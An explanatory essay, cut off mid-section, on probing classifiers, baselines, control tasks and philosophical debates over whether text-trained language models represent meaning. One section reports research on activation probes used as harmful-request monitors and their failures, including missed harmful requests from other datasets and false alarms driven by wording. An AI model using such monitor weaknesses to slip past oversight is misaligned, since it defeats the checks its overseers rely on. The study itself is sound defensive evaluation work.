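# When a neural network can be said to represent meaning rather than surface features

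## What it takes to say that a network represents meaning

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using weights set by training. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, or hidden states. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations, often thousands of numbers long, for every token at every layer. Engineers don't decide what any of these numbers stands for. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and the activations take on whatever values help produce those outputs.

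Researchers want to know whether such numbers ever represent what a text means or only record its wording. Most attempts to find out have used probes.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked as past or present tense, runs them through the network without changing its weights, and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and turn the sums into a probability for each label. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, write this as softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations and the probe learns only W and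 b.

The held-out items matter because a probe on several thousand activations has at least as many adjustable weights, enough to memorise a small training set. Even if the training and test sets share no items, they may share words. If "walked" appears in both, the probe can learn a fact about "walked" instead of a fact about tense. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten probing tasks for networks that encode sentences. To guard against this problem in the tense task, they made sure that no target verb form occurs in both the training and the test data.

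The method is about a decade old. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to 2015 work on word vectors. A year later, Alain and Bengio applied it to image networks and compared their probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many points at once. Researchers studying recurrent language networks called their probes "diagnostic classifiers". Engineers now run probes on live systems. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) describes monitors that read a language model's hidden state and flag a malicious request before the model acts on it.

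### Surface form, syntax and semantics

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same five words in a different order. Both the words and their order are surface features, which are properties of the form that one can compute without interpreting the text. Syntax is the set of rules by which words combine, and it gives both sentences the same structure of subject, verb and object. Semantics is what the sentences mean, and it differs because the man is hurt in the first and the dog in the second. A classifier that uses only word counts cannot distinguish the sentences, but one that checks whether "dog" comes before "bit" can, without representing what "bit" means.

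Programs have the same three levels.

```
x = 3
y = x + 2
x = y * 2
```

The variable names, the number of lines and the plus sign are surface features. The syntax is that each line assigns the value of an expression to a name. The semantics is what happens when the program runs: x becomes 3, then y becomes 5, then x becomes 10. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, use a standard definition in which a program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. A trace is the sequence of states the program passes through on a given input. Renaming x to "total" throughout changes every line of the text but leaves the computation the same, whereas replacing the plus with a minus changes only one character but makes x end at 2.

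Researchers sometimes draw these lines in different places. Conneau and colleagues classed tense as semantic but conceded that the boundary with syntax is "somewhat arbitrary". *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) includes a "semantic" task in which a probe had to detect type names with two letters swapped. The probe reached 86.85% accuracy with a model trained only on English text and 97.20% with the best code model. A misspelling is visible in the characters, so a high score on this task is weak evidence that a model represents what programs do when they run.

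### An invented example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model keeps track of what is in a chest as a short story unfolds. (*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tests for facts such as whether a chest is empty.) The researcher labels each story by whether the chest is empty at the end and holds back 1,000 stories for testing, half with each label. A probe trained on the model's internal activations labels 900 correctly. Guessing the same label every time gets 500 right. Another classifier, which only counts the words in each story without using the network, gets 860 right, because stories that end with an empty chest contain more words like "took" and "removed".

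The word-count classifier is a model-free baseline, meaning a predictor or similarity measure that uses the input but no activations from the network under test.

| Comparison | Gap | What it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe (90%) against commonest label (50%) | 40 points | The activations allow a probe to predict the label |
| Word counts (86%) against commonest label (50%) | 36 points | The vocabulary of these stories gives most of the labels away |
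| Probe (90%) against word counts (86%) | 4 points | The activations offer the probe something that word counts do not offer this classifier |

A paper that reports only the first row leaves out the comparison that bears on meaning. It is also easy to read too much into the 4-point gap. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 1.5 points on 1,000 stories, so the gap is probably real. On 200 stories it would be about 3.2 points, and chance could easily produce the same result. The comparison is also only with word counts, so activations that recorded word order but nothing about chests might be enough to produce the gap.

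A gap of zero also would not show that the network fails to track the chest. The network might track it very well, but the stories' vocabulary might reveal so much about the chest that the comparison has little room to show a gap.

We can learn more from which stories each predictor gets wrong. The word-count classifier fails on 140 stories. Suppose the probe gets 120 of those right, and 780 of the other 860. It then does nearly as well where vocabulary misleads (86%) as where vocabulary helps (91%), which is hard to explain if the probe relies on vocabulary. Suppose instead that it gets 50 of the 140 right and 850 of the others. Its total is still 900, but now it looks like a slightly better word counter. *Structured but Silent* (2026) constructs 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, and the probes still beat three text-only classifiers on them.

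Published numbers can look much like the invented ones. In the tense task of Conneau and colleagues, always guessing the most common label gives 50.0% accuracy, a classifier on weighted word counts gives 77.7%, and probes on trained encoders give between about 80% and 91.5%. The training and test sets had different target verbs, but word counts still helped because verbs in the same sentence tend to share a tense. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe reached 98.2% on whether a question fell before or after the model's training cutoff, but text features alone reached 94% to 95% because the year in the question is nearly enough to determine the answer. A probe predicting whether the model would refuse a question or make up an answer had a clearer advantage, beating word statistics by 7.4 points.

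### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest thing one can conclude from a probe is that a property is decodable: a probe predicts it on unseen inputs better than guessing would. This is less of an achievement than it sounds, because the text already contains whatever the activations have to offer about the label. If X is the text, H the activations that the network computes from it and Z the label, then

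I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A powerful enough probe could therefore do at least as well on the raw text. Alain and Bengio, who make this point about image networks, conclude that layers supply convenience. The printed bytes of a photograph of a lion hold at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person see the lion in time to run.

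If what matters is how easily a probe can extract the property, then the probe has to be simple. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, say linear probes are popular because they are unlikely to be mistaken for a large network that solves the task unaided. The dispute over decodability is about that confusion. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* asks whether a successful probe has revealed something about the representation or has "just learn[ed] the task itself". Control tasks, which make the probe learn arbitrary labels, are one way to measure the difference.

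A stronger claim is that the property can be decoded more accurately than surface features alone would allow. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. The activations may carry only the word's identity, which would be enough for the probe to succeed because most words have a usual category. Much of the technical disagreement is about this claim. People disagree about how good a model-free baseline must be before beating it means much, and whether tests of relations among activations, such as distances, are any less affected by surface similarity than tests of single labels. They also disagree about whether program code can be used to separate syntax from semantics, as Jin and Rinard tried to do by changing the meanings of a small language's instructions.

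Even if the probe beats every known baseline, the network may not use the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. Claiming that the network uses the property requires evidence linking the activations to the output. This usually comes from causal interventions, in which researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Belinkov reports studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether probes find the features that a model uses. Evidence of use is also not enough to show that the network represents meaning, since a spam filter can run entirely on word counts and altering its activations would still change its classifications.

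The strongest claim is that a network's state means a property, as a mark on a map stands for a harbour. This takes more than carrying information, because a state that means something can be wrong, as a map can. Smoke carries information about fire, in a stock example used by *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), but smoke without a fire is not an error. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore sets three criteria: the activations bear information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts similar criteria for information and use but treats the misrepresentation criterion as unnecessary. An older dispute is about whether a network trained only on text could have meaningful states at all, even if a probe can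 read them accurately.

For every one of these claims, a researcher can choose among many layers, probes, baselines and scores. Someone who makes those choices after seeing the results has a good chance of finding a combination in which the probe beats the baseline. Pre-registration, which means recording the analysis and the scores that will count as success beforehand, limits that freedom, but it doesn't fix a weak baseline.

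### Detectors that read the wording

The difference between meaning and surface features matters when people rely on a probe to catch dangerous requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven language models, each probe using one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out items from the same collections, but the probes mostly failed on harmful requests from other collections. The accuracy of one probe, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 99.6% to 13.0%. A simple classifier based on single words and short word sequences also scored above 95% on most of the original pairs of collections, so the probes may have relied on wording too.

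Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content into other sentence patterns, most of the false alarms disappeared. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The training data is probably partly to blame, since it had only one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless ones, and a probe could use any consistent difference in phrasing to tell them apart.

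*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that even ordinary typos break probes that read the activations at a single token, but that reading a few tokens later can fix this.

The probes' failures on harmful requests do not show that the networks could not distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. When Wang and colleagues prompted three of the models to classify requests as safe or unsafe, the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection tried, including the two sets of harmful requests on which the probes had failed.

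## Whether text alone can supply meaning

A model trained only on text has never seen a chest. If a probe decodes "empty" from its activations, the researcher still has to explain how a state learned only from text could be about a chest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half thought that text-only training could give a model a nontrivial understanding of language. Much of the split comes from different views of what "meaning" is, and Millière (2026) traces the wider debate over language models to long-standing philosophical disagreements about language and cognition.

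### Meaning as a link between words and intentions

The best-known case against text-only learning comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call any observable realisation of language its form, whether marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding is getting from e to i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, so it lies outside language. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across contexts, but they require it to connect with something outside language too.

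Under those definitions, the argument is that text-only training supplies many examples of expressions (e) but none of communicative intents (i), so the training data lack one side of the relation the model would have to learn.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and illustrates this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. Small talk goes well because it only has to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus answers "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that to similarly worded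 messages. A may accept the answer, but only because A gives it meaning. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot send a useful reply.

The story contains a point about reference and a prediction about behaviour. The point, which follows from the set-up, is that the octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. The prediction is that a system that learns only from form will eventually fail to write sensible replies. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, an early language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They argue that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that it can't generalise. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most language models can memorise only a small fraction of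 their training text, so they must have some other way of guessing the next word. If a model does write sensible replies, that counts against the prediction but not against the definition.

Bender and Koller make the same argument about code. In their example, a model trains on all the well-formed Java on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and is then asked to execute a program. They call the test "ridiculous", but hold that a system that knew what Java means could pass it. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should output. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. They add that its developer would have to build in the ability to recognise and interpret the tests, and they count that as partial grounding, meaning a partial connection to something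 beyond form. Their argument doesn't apply to models that train on more than form, such as text paired with photographs.

### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the objection about unit tests into mathematics. A line such as `assert x == 3` tells a reader that two expressions have the same value at that point, since programmers mostly write assertions that hold. Merrill and colleagues give an imaginary learner unlimited access to facts of this sort. The learner can name two expressions e and e′ and a context κ (the text before and after), and an oracle answers

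ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. The learner finds out whether two values match but never sees the values. Its job is to turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations and a context whether the expressions are equal there. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation, and they treat it as their test of understanding.

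Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can always emulate a strongly transparent language, one in which every expression keeps its value wherever it is valid. In a language of integers and plus signs, for example, 2+6 is 8 in any context. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle about whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first match. The search always ends because the expression itself is among the strings. The position of the first match is the representation, so 2+2, 3+1 and 4 all have the same one.

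Calling this position the meaning of "4" is odd, because it sorts expressions correctly into groups of equals but nothing about it picks out the number four. Someone who thinks meaning must connect language to something outside it will say that the learner has only learned which expressions are synonymous.

Variables break transparency, because x can be 3 in one program and 5 in another. The negative theorem uses programs of this form:

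```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here n stands for an ordinary numeral that differs from program to program, and M is a number, possibly infinite, that is fixed for the language but hidden from the learner. The learner has to represent leq() and True so that the second program can determine when they are equal. Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the oracle answers each time that they are equal. Those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit M = 1,001, and the two languages differ at n = 1,001. Asking about larger numbers doesn't help, because some larger finite M would fit those answers too, and the learner has to stop asking at some point. Emulation is therefore impossible for this family of languages, even though anyone who knew M would find every program trivial.

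The result depends on some demanding assumptions. The learner must be right in every context, with no errors and no upper limit on n, and must handle the whole family of languages without knowing M in advance. (If n has a maximum, a binary search finds the answer in a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with that maximum.) Values depend only on the surrounding text, not on the state of the world. The oracle, however, gives the learner much more information than real text, which contains a limited number of assertions. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code.

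The theorem also doesn't show that the learner fails for lack of grounding. A learner who could run these programs and read the printed results would find out, one n at a time, whether n is below M, but would fail for the same reason: both learners have finite evidence about infinitely many cases.

### Meaning as a role among other states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for, is the key to meaning. The word "justice" means something although nobody can point to its referent, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Reference also explains little about the meaning of words for ordinary objects. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. Roughly,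 it is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered.

On this account, the meaning of a concept lies mostly in its conceptual role, the way it connects to other concepts. The concept of a stamp, for example, connects to payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. The same goes for force, mass and acceleration in f = m · a. Few people can say what mass ultimately is, but most can still think meaningfully about the equation because they know how the three quantities relate.

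Piantadosi and Hill argue that text could carry conceptual roles because people used their concepts to produce it. Similarly, someone can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Mathematicians have also shown that one can sometimes recover the shape of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single changing quantity. These examples don't prove that language models recover conceptual roles. Piantadosi and Hill treat that as an empirical question on which the evidence so far is promising but partial, and they don't claim that models match human meaning. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes a related framework taken from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a sentence's meaning lies in the inferences it takes part in.

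A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam challenges the idea that a word's conceptual role fixes what it refers to. Twin Earth looks exactly like Earth, but the liquid in its lakes is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences from the word "water", but their words refer to different liquids. This is partly compatible with Piantadosi and Hill's view, because they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. But they also write that having the right relationships lets a person determine the reference, and Twin Earth is a counterexample if those relationships are only the ones among a speaker's concepts.

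### Reference through a history of use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, draw a different conclusion from Twin Earth. They agree with the sceptics that meaning requires reference, but they deny that reference depends on what the speaker knows or has experienced. Suppose Luke's only information about the mathematician Peano is one sentence, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, even though his one substantial belief fits Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their pattern would have no such history and would refer to nobody.

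A model's training text has the same sort of history as the sentence Luke read. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model receives more than form, because the words in its training text already have a history of referring. That history can fix what the model's own words refer to, whether or not the model has access to it.

This works only if the model belongs to the speech community, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it does, because membership may depend on the speaker's intentions. They think speakers need not consciously intend to follow the community's usage, since children refer to things without any such thought. But some implicit intention may still be necessary, and they leave open whether models have one. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models cannot plausibly have the right intentions, and that deferring to other speakers is no substitute.

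Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first try to explain how a model's output could have meaning without assuming that the model has intentions. If a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a photocopier by accident, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They call this derivative meaning. New sentences are harder to explain. A program that draws single words at random might print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but this would be a fluke, and Lederman and Mahowald judge the string as a whole to be meaningless. They think modern models are different because how intelligible their output is depends on how intelligible their training text is, and a model trained on gibberish would almost certainly produce gibberish.

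They then raise a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure and describe the person under an invented name. It described a "Marion Starlight" who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from the training text. The simplest explanation may be that the model intended the name to refer to him. Interpretationists can accept this explanation, because they hold that a system has intentions if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well.

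### A map of the positions

Søgaard sorts the views by whether they grant language models inferential semantics (relations between pieces of text) and referential semantics (connections between text and the world). In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that a model's internal states can be about the world. Søgaard reads them as attributing referential semantics only to chatbots trained with human feedback.

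| Position | Holders include | Source of the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No semantics | Bender and Koller | None in text-only training |
| Inferential only | Piantadosi and Hill | Relations among the model's own states |
| Inferential and referential, from internal structure | Søgaard, in earlier work | A match between the model's internal structure and the structure of the world |
| Inferential and referential, from history | Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald | A causal chain from earlier uses of the words |
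| Referential for chatbots only | Coelho Mollo and Millière | Feedback from people |

Søgaard now defends the view that internal structure and history both contribute to reference. One of Søgaard's arguments against the chatbot position is that if fine-tuning (further training on dialogue or feedback) happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, the position would imply that only one of two identical models had referential semantics. Søgaard finds this absurd. I doubt that an externalist, who thinks that reference depends on history outside the speaker, has to agree, since the ants' pattern and Luke's message are also identical and only one of them refers.

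It seems better to argue that, if a causal connection to text were enough, a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would understand language. Lederman and Mahowald could answer that such a model doesn't produce intelligible text, but that answer relies on what the model has learned as well as on its history.

### Newman's objection

If meaning lies in internal structure, a model's states must be arranged like something else, such as human concepts or the colours. This requirement is very easy to meet because, given enough items, some relation among them will always mirror any structure one likes. Williams (2025) raises this worry in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* and traces it back at least to Newman in 1928.

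In order of hue, red is next to orange, orange is next to yellow, and yellow is next to green. A simplified model might have a single activation for each word.

| Word | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| red | 7 |
| orange | 2 |
| yellow | 9 |
| green | 4 |

We can define a relation R that holds between the activations 7 and 2, 2 and 9, and 9 and 4, and between no other pairs. Two colours are then neighbours exactly when their activations stand in R, so the mapping preserves the structure. But R is just the list of neighbouring colours rewritten in numbers, and the same construction works with any four different objects. The existence of some relation among the states that mirrors the colours therefore shows only that there are enough states.

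One reply is to choose the relation beforehand, for example numerical order. The activations 7, 2, 9, 4 neither rise nor fall steadily, so the claim that they follow the order of the colours is false, which at least shows that the claim has content. The researcher also has to fix beforehand which activation goes with which colour. If we could decide afterwards that 2 stands for red, 4 for orange, 7 for yellow and 9 for green, the activations would follow the colour order, as any four different numbers would. With both choices fixed, 2 of the 24 possible arrangements pass (one rising, one falling), so the probability of passing by chance is 1 in 12. With ten colours, it is about 1 in 1.8 million.

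With thousands of activations for each word, a linear probe can almost always find weights that put four colour words in any order the researcher wants. The order may therefore come from the probe rather than the network, so the test has to include colours the probe was not trained on.

Søgaard replies to Newman that a match is not trivial because the measure of distance between a model's states is fixed. That measure is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of activations. Søgaard also says that the mappings are at best homomorphisms, which preserve structure but, unlike isomorphisms, need not be exact and one-to-one, so objections to isomorphisms don't apply to them. I think this second argument is backwards, since every isomorphism is also a homomorphism and a looser standard is easier to meet by accident.

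Translation provides better evidence. Søgaard cites work in which researchers extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word spaces of two languages, without using any translated pairs. If all mappings were equally good, the researchers could not have used the geometry to find the right translations. Bender and Koller concede that unsupervised translation would seem to contradict their conclusion if it became as accurate as supervised translation, but they suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. Two bodies of text could also have a similar structure without either model having any access to the world. Søgaard therefore claims only "weak" reference here, meaning reference to another representation of the world.

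Williams prefers a different reply, that the model must exploit the correspondence, so that its success depends on how good the match is. This rules out coincidences, but the model might still be exploiting only the statistics of colour words, which resemble the colours because people talk about colours as they see them.

Williams separates these by asking what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task were to name the capital, but right if it were to predict what people write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has. Initial training rewards predicting the actual next token, while later training on human feedback rewards answers that reviewers prefer. Even training on feedback may not settle which task the model has, because reviewers who had missed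 the news would also prefer "Warsaw".

### When a probe is relevant

Bender and Koller define meaning in a way that rules out learning it from text alone, so no probing result could show that a text-only model has learned it. They still welcome probing as a way to find out what models do learn, which they call an incomplete "reflection" of meaning. If a model has also trained on pictures or feedback, their argument doesn't apply, and probing may reveal something about meaning.

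The second program in Merrill and colleagues' definition of emulation, which compares two representations, does much the same job as a probe. However, a probe that is correct for every n up to 1,000 might fail at 1,001, so no finite test can establish the exact emulation they require.

Probing matters most to Piantadosi and Hill. They hold that researchers can't determine what a model means from its architecture, training data and objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. A probe for one label gives only part of the evidence they want. Reading "empty" off the activations doesn't show that this state is connected in the right way to the states for "open" or "take out", so tests that compare distances among many states suit their view better. Williams holds that even a good match among distances needs further evidence that the model uses it.

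For a pure externalist, probing is irrelevant to whether a word refers. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even though Luke would do badly on any test of facts about him. Finding detailed and accurate information about Peano in a model would not establish that its word refers if the model were outside the speech community. Probing could matter indirectly if membership required an implicit intention and someone knew how to look for one in the activations. Interpretationists would look at the model's behaviour instead.

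*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Ellie Pavlick the view that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should settle it by studying a model's representations. This approach can work only if meaning depends at least partly on what those representations are like. Bender and Koller deny this for text-only models, and a pure externalist denies it for reference.

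## The view that decodable information beyond a baseline is evidence

If Pavlick is right that researchers can learn about meaning by studying a model's representations, they still have to decide what counts as evidence. On the most permissive view, activations are evidence of a semantic representation to the extent that they make a semantic property easier to predict than surface features alone do. A larger gain over a better baseline is stronger evidence, though no single score is conclusive. Most of the work behind this view has gone into measuring the gain.

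Raw accuracy is a poor measure because a flexible probe may have learned the task itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), in a summary of the criticism, notes that accuracy also varies with the size of the probe, the amount of training data and the training settings.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. A probe could do well by memorising each word's usual tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of memorising "verb" for "walk".

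To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang take every distinct word in the corpus and draw a tag for it at random, giving common tags a higher chance. They then put that tag on every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "past-tense verb", it is a past-tense verb throughout the training and test data. Finally, they train a second probe of the same design on the same activations, using the random tags as labels. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Apart from lucky guesses, it can be right only about words that it saw in training. The measure they propose is

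selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on ELMo, a recurrent language network from 2018 with one word-level layer and two layers above it that take account of context. These are the results for the first contextual layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
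| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has 1,000 hidden units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe has more than a million weights, compared with about 46,000 for the linear one, so it can memorise far more. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random tags for most words could have memorised the real ones too. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

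A simple probe is not always the better choice. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. In the control version, each distinct word is randomly assigned to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word, and does so in every sentence. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was negative, but it was 3.3 points more accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that some information about sentence structure may be there in a form that the simplest probe can't read.

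Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear tagging probe is more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to decode there.

### What selectivity leaves open

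High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes meaning, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. English words that end in "-ly" are often adverbs, so a probe that uses only spelling will do fairly well on the real tags. It will do badly on the random tags, which have nothing to do with spelling, so it will be highly selective even though spelling is a surface feature. High selectivity does make it unlikely that the probe memorised the words one at a time.

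A researcher who suspects another surface feature can build a control task around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe might score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe that detected only position would do about equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.

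The control task must also give the probe something to memorise. Feng, Ma and colleagues (*Learning to Look at the Other Side*, 2025) probed Llama models and BERT, a language model from 2018, for semantic properties such as whether the subject of a sentence is animate. A probe on BERT's activations for the first word of each sentence scored 94.2% with the real labels and 51.8% with random ones, and they conclude that their probes are highly selective. But if each sentence drew its own random label, as scores so close to 50% suggest, no probe could have beaten guessing on the test set, however well it memorised. Even with this easy comparison, one Llama probe barely beat its control when the task was to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. It scored 56.8% with real labels and 56.1% with random ones, a difference of two sentence pairs out of 280.

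In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising memorisation, since people learn words partly by memorising them. They also point out that a control task removes ambiguity, because it gives each word one tag everywhere, whereas an English word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words.

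Success on the control task is also probably not due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the same linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first contextual layer and 65.2% on its second, whereas the two figures should be equal if only the probe mattered. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations.

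### Counting effort as well as accuracy

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe that was accurate and selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put the effort of extraction into the score itself. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, that Bob has only the activations, and that Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability of p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where xᵢ is the list of activations, the labels cost

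−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. A confident and correct prediction costs almost nothing, whereas a confident mistake is expensive. Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, however, so the cost of getting one to him counts as well. The total is the description length.

Voita and Titov calculate description length in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, and weights whose exact values matter little take few bits to send. In the online code, she sends the labels in blocks, and after each block she and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far.

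Suppose Alice has labels for 1,000 of the chest stories and sends the first 100 at one bit each. With one network's activations, a probe trained on those 100 stories needs 0.3 bits per label, and further training doesn't improve it. The other 900 labels take 270 bits, for a total of 370. With a second network's activations, the probe needs 0.9 bits per label after 100 stories, 0.7 after 200 and 0.3 after 400. The total is 100 + 90 + 140 + 180 = 510 bits. Both probes end up at 0.3 bits per label, but the label was easier to learn from the first network.

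This makes a large difference at ELMo's word-level layer. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags there and 96.3% on the random ones, which alone would suggest that ELMo represents random tags better than grammar. Accuracy was probably higher on the random tags because they depend only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. The variational code was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

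The variational method also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. At the first contextual layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

The online and variational codes usually agree, but not always. Voita and Titov also compared trained ELMo with a version that had random weights above the word-level layer. On the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the trained network gave a shorter online code for the second contextual layer (55 kilobits against 65) but a slightly longer variational code (56.8 against 54.3). A short code also doesn't separate meaning from surface form, because a rule based on spelling can take very few bits to send.

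### The data-processing objection

Pimentel and colleagues think it is a mistake to restrain the probe at all. They define the information that activations R carry about a property Y as the mutual information

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

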